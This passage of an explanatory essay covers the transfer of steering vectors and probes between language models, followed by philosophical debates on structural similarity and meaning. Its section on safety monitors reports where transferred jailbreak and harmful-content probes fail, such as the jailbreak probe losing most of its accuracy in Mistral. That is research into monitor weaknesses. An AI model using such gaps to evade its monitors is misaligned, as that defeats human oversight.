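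One feature in GPT-2 small switches off an attention head by directing the head's attention to the marker at the start of the text. After the feature was transferred to GPT-2 medium, it did the same to one head, but Chen and colleagues also found it activating attention there, which they could not explain.

Two other teams also found that steering vectors transfer within a model family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, fitted an affine map from Gemma 2 2B to 9B on ten million tokens. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, the 9B model's responses to the transferred vectors correlated strongly with its responses to its own vectors. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports similar effects in most cases when vectors from Llama 3 1B and 3B steered the 8B model. The map used there was fitted only on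 the models' unembeddings.

### Steering across model families

Models from different families are trained on different data and usually split text into tokens differently. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, transferred steering vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For two of the concepts, happiness and fear, another language model rated how strongly the answers expressed the emotion, on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows the ratings averaged over all the models and pairs.

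| Steering vector | Happiness | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| The model's own | 8.1 | 7.6 |
| Another model's, with a map fitted on examples of the same concept | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Another model's, with a map fitted on a different concept | 6.3 | 5.0 |

The apparently perfect transfer in the third row comes from a test that is too easy. Researchers build a steering vector from differences between the activations of paired texts, such as a happy one and a sad one. If they fit the map on those same texts, and there are fewer texts than dimensions, the map can usually reproduce every target activation exactly. The transferred vector is then a combination of the target model's own differences, even if the two models have nothing in common. In the fourth row, which avoids this problem, the transferred vectors kept about 40% of the effect of the target model's own vector for happiness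 and 15% for fear.

Sadeghi and Becker also avoid it, because they fitted their maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma on 12,800 neutral texts. They point out that probes and steering vectors need different translations. Let M be the matrix that takes activations from model A to model B, and N the one that takes them back. A steering vector v is a change in the activation, so it becomes Mv. A probe w becomes Nᵀw, as it did for models with identical outputs. The two translations agree if the map is a rotation, but not in general.

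When used for steering, transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of the target's own, while transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of above-chance performance. The probe did better in 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models and two concepts). This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive under the criteria that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps also fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so they may account for part of the loss in steering.

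Rotation alone recovered less in another test across model families. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compares truthfulness scores from Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Rotation raised their correlation from 0.10 to 0.31, still below the level within a family.

### Comparing effects directly

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared activations by their effect on the model's output instead of by what they track. They measured how small changes at one layer affect the final layer, averaged over many texts. From this they got a vector for each word, the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They then compared how these vectors are arranged for 1,456 words in 207 pairs of language models from different families. In late layers the average similarity score (CKA) was 0.78, compared with 0.002 after shuffling the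 words. The models' output vectors for words (unembeddings) scored 0.64 on their own, so much of the agreement is already present in them.

They then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer the vectors of 300 other words. The rotated vectors had 92% of the steering effect of vectors transferred with the best unrestricted linear map. This figure compares two maps and doesn't measure how close either comes to the target model's own vectors. A similar rotation worked between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. The language model's vector for an object left out of the fitting raised that object's score in the classifier above almost all others.

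Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, transferred whole activations between models each trained on a single language. They first fitted a rotation on translated sentences. Then, while a German model was completing a sentence about a capital city, they replaced one of its activations with a rotated one from an English model. In most cases the German model switched to the English model's answer. The German model could therefore use a fact from the English model, even though the two shared no training text.

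### Safety monitors from Qwen to Mistral

A safety monitor only has to read a concept, so it needs less agreement between models than steering does. Lee and Kondor trained eleven probes on Qwen2.5 7B and transferred them to other models. They fitted the maps between models on activations from the same unlabelled texts and used the target model's labels only for testing. Each result below is the probability that a probe scores an example with the concept higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

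| Concept | Qwen 7B (source) | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Randomly initialised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

For toxicity and sentiment, the transferred probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The jailbreaking probe, which detects attempts to get around a model's safety training, lost most of its advantage over chance in Mistral but not in Qwen 3B. A developer who had tested only toxicity and sentiment would not have expected the loss in Mistral.

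Lee and Kondor also had Mistral write eight answers to each prompt and used the transferred probes to pick one. This reduced the share of harmful requests Mistral complied with from 74% to 58%. But the probes only selected from finished answers, so the result doesn't show that Mistral's own refusals depend on the same directions.

Their method maps only the probe-visible quotient, the part of the activation space that the chosen probes can detect, so we can check whether the probes cover a new concept. In the earlier example with three neurons, where one probe reads fur and the other whiskers, a new probe that adds the two lies entirely within the covered space, and one that reads the third neuron lies entirely outside it. The *in-span fraction* measures how much of a new probe's direction lies within the covered space. Calculating it requires no labels from the target model.

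A probe that detects privacy violations had an in-span fraction of only 0.014 with a bank of eight other probes. It scored 0.68 in Mistral when transferred through the quotient, but 0.93 when transferred through a map between the full activation spaces. Lee and Kondor count a transfer as a *silent failure* if the in-span fraction is below 0.05 and the full map scores at least 0.75 in all three target models. Silent failures occurred for 5 of 21 concepts when the bank had eleven probes, and for 8 of 21 when it had five.

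The name is misleading, because these transfers worked when the researchers tested them with labels, although nothing beforehand had indicated that they would. A low in-span fraction therefore means that the chosen probes don't cover the concept. The two models may still share it, and the full map's score of 0.93 suggests that Qwen and Mistral both represent privacy violations.

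## Does the same structure mean the same concept?

Transferred probes and steering vectors show that parts of two models can correspond in their relations and even in their effects. Whether those parts also represent the same thing is a separate question. Philosophers debated it in the 1990s, when the networks they discussed had only a few neurons in the layer under study. A mathematician had raised one of the main difficulties in 1928.

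### Positions along axes

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, a view known as *state-space semantics*. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes his early version, in which each neuron stands for one property that matters to the task, and its activation shows how much the input has that property. Two concepts are alike if their positions are close together.

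Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected in 1992 that this works only inside a single space. In the cat detector, (3, 1) means much fur and few whiskers. The same numbers in another network mean the same thing only if its axes also stand for fur and whiskers. But deciding whether two axes have the same meaning is as hard as deciding whether two concepts do, so the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain.

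They also objected to *semantic holism*, the view that the content of each of a person's thoughts depends on the content of all the others. If a word's position relative to everything else in a person's space determines its meaning, and no two people's spaces are alike, then no two people ever mean the same thing by a word.

Churchland changed his account in response. The later version relies on where activations lie relative to one another, so the axes no longer need a meaning. We can average a network's activations for each category to get a typical point, and the distances between these points should reflect how alike the categories are.

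### Distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, turned this idea into a measurement. They correlated the distances between inputs as represented in one network with the distances between the same inputs in another, an early form of representational similarity analysis. This works for networks with different numbers of neurons and doesn't require knowing what any neuron stands for.

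One test of the method used networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were measurements of light at different wavelengths, encoded in four ways, as if seen by four species with different eyes.

| Encoding | What the network received for one sample |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings as decimals between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | The same readings as 8-digit binary numbers, so 96 inputs |
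| Gaussian | Each reading spread over five inputs, strongest near its value |
| Sequential | The three digits of the sample's number in a list sorted by colour |

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks with three hidden neurons on each encoding. Correlations between networks with the same encoding were above 0.87. Correlations across the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were above 0.8, and those with the sequential networks were somewhat lower. The real and Gaussian inputs already had a correlation of nearly 1, so the agreement between networks trained on them means little. The binary inputs had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the real and Gaussian inputs, so training made those networks more alike than their inputs.

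In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell used two encodings and varied the number of hidden neurons from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden neurons failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that shared an encoding had an average correlation of 0.93, but the correlation between networks with different encodings was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell suspected that they hadn't trained these networks for long enough. Their evidence that size matters little is therefore stronger than their evidence that the encoding matters little.

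Shared labels could also explain part of the high correlations. Suppose two networks both put each of five equally common categories in a tight cluster, but arrange the clusters independently. About a fifth of all pairs of items are then very close together in both networks. If the distances between clusters have a standard deviation of a quarter of their average, the correlation is still about 0.76, even though categories that are close together in one network are no more likely to be close together in the other.

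Townsend later trained many more small networks. Those that classified colours consistently developed an arrangement that suited their task and matched human colour judgements. But networks that recognised faces could be accurate with different arrangements, so the same task does not guarantee the same structure. Some of these arrangements didn't match people's sense of which faces look alike.

### Similar states and similar meanings

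Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answered a different question. An axis in a neural space represents a neuron's activity, while an axis in a semantic space represents a property such as hardness. A method that finds similar states in brains of different sizes is useful, but someone still has to show that similar states have similar meanings.

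Fodor and Lepore imagine two people who agree on how hard, dark and heavy rocks are. One of them also classifies things by how alive they are, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The two people's spaces match on three axes, but Fodor and Lepore doubt that the two have similar concepts of a rock.

This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that two spaces can be compared through a smaller space that fits inside both. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's measure, which uses distances in the whole space. If a network represented rocks as alive, rocks would be closer to turtles and farther from bricks in its space, and the correlation would fall. But with hundreds of other items in the comparison, it might fall very little.

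Fodor and Lepore also point out that things are always similar in some respect, and that the respect can matter. A landscape with a tiger in it may look much like one without, but an animal needs to tell them apart. A theory that replaces sameness of meaning with a degree of similarity needs a way to identify which small differences are important, and a distance doesn't provide one.

Two sets of concepts can have exactly the same distances between them and still be about different things. Suppose three colours lie at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from one another in one network, and three musical notes lie at the same distances in another. Blind matching pairs each colour with a note in the only way that preserves every distance, even though no colour is the same concept as any note.

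### Newman's objection

In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. For example, we can know that the causes of high and low notes form a series, but not what those causes are like in themselves. The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this leaves us with almost no knowledge of that world.

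Two systems have the same structure in Newman's sense if they are isomorphic. He compared a group of people, some of whom know each other, with a map that has a dot for each person and a line joining each pair of acquaintances. The group and the map have the same structure, even though people are nothing like dots and knowing someone is nothing like a line.

One of his examples is a group of four in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and nobody knows anyone else, which is the square again. In logic, a relation can be any set of pairs, so a lemon, a brick, a song and the number 7 also form a square if we choose the pairs lemon-brick, brick-song, song-7 and 7-lemon. We could do the same with any other four things.

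If we say only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure, we have therefore said little beyond how many things there are. *Is Structure Not Enough* (Votsis, 2003) explains that this is a problem because knowledge of the external world should depend on observation, but once we know the number of things, the rest of Russell's claim follows from logic.

Russell could reply that an arbitrary list of pairs is not a real relation. Newman answers with an example of four objects named a, α, β and γ. The seemingly arbitrary list a-α, a-β, a-γ contains exactly the pairs whose names come from different alphabets, which is a real relation, if a trivial one. Russell would then have to exclude trivial relations, but if all we know about two relations is which things they connect, we can't judge which is more important.

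Newman concluded that Russell must allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, such as two events being next to each other in a causal chain. The theory is then a substantial claim, but Russell can no longer hold that we know only structure.

Lutz, in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim. If Russell claims only that there are some relations or other, his claim amounts to one about how many things there are. But if he specifies a particular structure, the claim is far from trivial, because it describes how the relations are arranged, though not which objects stand in them.

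Comparisons between networks usually avoid trivial matches because researchers choose a relation, such as the distance between two activations, and measure it. A similar problem arises when they allow too many maps. For example, invertible linear maps can match even unrelated layers when there are too few inputs.

### Quine's proxies and Putnam's cats

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that even all the true sentences of a language don't determine what its words refer to. According to Reynolds's *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, his favourite argument relies on *proxy functions*. A proxy function gives each object a stand-in, and no two objects share one. We then reinterpret each name as referring to its object's stand-in, and each description as true of the stand-ins of the things it originally described. In an example from *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a set of lecture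 notes, Harry's stand-in is the whole world except Harry. "Tall" now applies to the stand-in of each tall thing, which is the whole world except that thing, so "Harry is tall" is still true.

For example, in a world of three objects, we replace the lemon with the tomato, the tomato with the plum, and the plum with the lemon.

| Expression | Usual interpretation | New interpretation |
|---|---|---|
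| "The lemon" | The lemon | The tomato |
| "The tomato" | The tomato | The plum |
| "The plum" | The plum | The lemon |
| "Is yellow" | True of the lemon | True of the tomato |
| "Is lighter than" | Lemon-tomato, lemon-plum, tomato-plum | Tomato-plum, tomato-lemon, plum-lemon |

"The lemon is lighter than the tomato" is now about the tomato and the plum. That pair is on the new list, so the sentence is still true. Every other sentence built from these expressions also keeps its truth value.

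An automorphism rearranges objects while keeping the relation between them fixed. The order from lightest to darkest has only the trivial automorphism, which leaves every object in place. The reinterpretation still works because it rearranges the objects and redefines the relation to match.

Hilary Putnam gave a similar argument in which sentences keep their truth values in every possible situation, not just the actual one. His best-known example, from 1981, is the sentence "A cat is on a mat".

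| Situation | "Cat" refers to | "Mat" refers to | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree | Cherries | Trees | True |
| A cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree | Cats | Mats | True |
| No cat is on a mat | Things of two kinds, none of which is on the other | | False |

The new interpretation gives the right answer in all three rows, and "on" keeps its ordinary meaning. Suppose the first situation contains only one cat, one mat, one cherry and one tree. Exchanging the cat with the cherry and the mat with the tree is then an automorphism of "on", meaning that it preserves which things are on which. The exchange would not preserve this in the second situation, so the interpretation doesn't use it there. Putnam's general proof doesn't need such symmetries, because it can reinterpret "on" as well.

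In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam used this kind of reasoning against a strong form of realism, which holds that even a theory that passes every possible test could be false. He argued that if words can be reinterpreted so freely, some interpretation will always make such a theory true.

These permutations are mathematically sound, but the conclusion about reference needs another premise. Nimtz (2005) explains in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* that Quine and Donald Davidson also believed that only people's use of language, described purely as behaviour, determines reference. Someone who thinks that other facts help determine it can accept the permutations and still hold that "lemon" refers to lemons.

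### What a lack of automorphisms rules out

Suppose two systems each contain a light, a middle and a dark grey. If we know that "lighter than" in the first system corresponds to "lighter than" in the second, only one matching works. If it might correspond to either "lighter than" or "darker than", two matchings work. If it can correspond to any set of pairs of greys, all six work, because we can define a relation to fit each one.

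The structure has no automorphism in any of these cases. What changes is how much we know about which relation corresponds to which.

| Argument | What it changes | Does a lack of automorphisms answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Locke's swapped colours | Which experience has which place, with all relations fixed | Yes |
| Unfamiliar colours in a familiar pattern | The experiences themselves | No |
| Colours matched with notes | What the items are about | No |
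| Newman's objection | Which relation has the structure | No |
| Quine's and Putnam's permutations | What names and relation words refer to, together | No, unless something else fixes the relations |

This is why the asymmetries of colour space can count against an undetected swap without settling what anyone's experience is like. Once the relations are fixed, the asymmetries leave at most one way to match two systems. But they can't determine what those relations are or show that the matched items have the same content.

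### Real relations

The obvious remedy is to allow only relations that really hold in the world, such as causation or similarity. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* defends a version of this on Russell's behalf, which takes relations "in intension", meaning that two relations can differ even if they connect exactly the same things.

Putnam replied to such remedies that if we add "words refer to what causes us to use them" to our theory, the word "causes" can be reinterpreted along with the rest. David Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), argued that this misunderstands the proposal, which requires reference to follow causation itself, however we interpret the word "causes". Lewis added that some groupings of things are more natural than others and so are better candidates for what words refer to. For example, cats are a more natural group than things that are cherries in some situations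 and cats in others.

Lewis's reply is easier to apply to a neural network than to Russell's unperceived world, because researchers can change one activation and measure the effect on another. This gives them direct evidence of the network's internal causal relations, so they don't have to rely on the network's own outputs to describe them.

Internal causal relations are still not enough to determine what an activation represents. Suppose two copies of an image classifier are connected to cameras, and one camera has its red and green channels swapped. The copies have the same weights, distances between activations and internal causal relations. But a red apple produces the same activation in one copy as a similar green apple produces in the other. If that activation represents a different colour in each copy, then what it represents depends partly on how the model is connected to the world.

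Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, build this into a theory of representation based on structural similarity. They distinguish a representation's *target*, the thing it refers to, from its *content*, the condition the target must meet for the representation to be accurate. To represent something, a system must refer to a target, identify some of its characteristics, and be able to evaluate that information, for example by noticing when two sources conflict. A correspondence that only an outside researcher notices therefore isn't yet a representation for the network. Representational similarity analysis can detect correspondences that such a system might use, but they accept that it can't fully describe how the system works.

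### How many anchors a symmetry needs

Another remedy is to use outside evidence to fix some matches, called *anchors*, before comparing any relations. For example, we can pair two networks' representations of the same photograph, or the experiences two people have when they both see blood and call it "red."

Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie in that order around a square.

| Corners matched in advance | Matchings that remain |
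|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Red | 2 |
| Red and green (opposite corners) | 2 |
| Red and yellow (adjacent corners) | 1 |

Once red is anchored, we can either leave the square alone or reflect it across the diagonal from red to green, which swaps yellow and blue. Anchoring green as well doesn't help because the reflection leaves green in place. Anchoring yellow instead rules out the reflection, which also settles where green and blue go. A new anchor is useful only if one of the remaining symmetries would move it.

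The number of anchors therefore depends more on the kind of symmetry than on the number of matchings. A ring of 72 evenly spaced hues has many more automorphisms than the square, but anchoring any two hues that aren't opposite each other is enough to fix the whole matching. Ten fully interchangeable neurons need nine anchors, because any two unanchored neurons could still be swapped.

If the map between two 768-dimensional spaces is a rotation or reflection, 767 linearly independent pairs of matching activations leave two possible maps, which differ by a reflection. A 768th independent pair leaves only one. An affine map also includes an unknown shift, so finding it takes 769 pairs whose activations don't all lie in a flat subspace with fewer dimensions. These counts assume exact activations and a map that fits perfectly. With real models, researchers need more pairs to average out the errors.

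Anchors also suggest an answer to a question Fodor and Lepore put to Churchland. If causal links to red things give the representation of red its meaning, they asked, why shouldn't links to dogs do the same for the representation of dogs, making positions unnecessary? In the square, two colours have outside links, and the other two get their counterparts from their relations to those. Position can therefore help find counterparts for concepts that have no direct link of their own. But Fodor and Lepore could still deny that having the right counterpart is the same as having the right meaning.

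Laakso and Cottrell used paired matching, which has an anchor for every point, so a symmetry in the distances could not make them mismatch samples. Because the models shared the same inputs, colours also could not be matched to notes.

Giving two models the same input pairs their whole activations but does not establish which concepts within them correspond. Two networks can respond to different properties of the same photograph, which is the problem behind the mimic effect that Dujmović and colleagues described. Matching a concept therefore requires inputs that separate it from the properties that usually occur with it.

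Quine could accept all these anchors. Whenever Harry walks into a room, the world minus Harry changes as well, so we can't tell from any pattern of inputs and outputs which of them the word "Harry" refers to. To rule out the world minus Harry, we need a further principle, such as that a name refers to the thing the light bounced off. But this problem matters less for comparing two networks than for a theory of reference, because if we reinterpret both networks with the same proxy function, their concepts still match, whatever they refer to.

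### When no relation registers the difference

A deflationary response to the remaining doubts is that a difference that changes no relation isn't a real difference, so there is nothing left to find. *Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* (Liu, 2024) defends this view for colour experience, using a comparison from physics.

The equations of general relativity keep their form if we smoothly relabel the points of spacetime. We can therefore take a solution in which a galaxy passes through a point E and turn it into one in which no galaxy does, without changing any observable fact. If the points exist independently of what happens at them, the theory can't determine whether the galaxy passes through E. In 1913 this *hole argument* led Albert Einstein to doubt equations with this property. Physicists now usually treat the two solutions as describing the same universe.

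Liu treats swapped colours in the same way, comparing a colour quale to a spacetime point and the similarities between colours to the distances between events. On this view, if two colour spaces have the same geometry and play the same role in a person's life, there is no further fact about whether their colours are the same.

This view doesn't require colour space to be asymmetrical. Liu rejects the claim that every quality space must be asymmetrical, and gives left and right as a counterexample, since someone can see that two things are on different sides without being able to say which side is which. Another example is a species of mantis shrimp whose eyes detect every kind of polarisation of light, which together form a symmetrical ball. This example is weaker, because evenly arranged stimuli don't guarantee evenly arranged perceptions, as the nine hues showed.

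Liu also appeals to colours that people can tell apart but can't recognise later. Many people can barely see a difference between lights of 550 and 554 nanometres side by side, and when shown only one, they can't say which it is. Liu cites experiments from the 1950s in which people could distinguish about 150 pure spectral colours but identify only about 15. Liu takes this as a sign that we perceive the distances between colours and not the colours themselves. A simpler explanation is that memory is less precise than vision. If so, each light may still look a particular way while it is visible.

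The opposing position, which Liu calls *qualia realism*, is that points in colour space exist in themselves, so it makes sense to ask whether the same light could produce a different point. Its defenders can appeal to the philosopher David Chalmers, who writes in a passage Liu quotes that even a complete explanation of how people distinguish, classify and report colours may leave open why experience accompanies these functions. They can also reject the comparison with physics, because people seem to be directly aware of what red looks like, while nobody claims to be directly aware of a bare point in spacetime.

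The hole argument can't settle this dispute. Liu accepts that even if two solutions are impossible to tell apart, it doesn't strictly follow that they describe the same reality. Concluding that they do is a matter of interpretation, and the realist refuses to draw that conclusion about experience.

There is much less reason to refuse in the case of a neural network's coordinates. If someone rotates a layer and adjusts the neighbouring weights, no input, output or distance changes, and nobody has suggested that the old axes had a meaning beyond these. For the two copies of the classifier with different cameras, a deflationist who counts only relations inside the network must say that their concepts are the same, but one who also counts relations to coloured objects can say that they differ.
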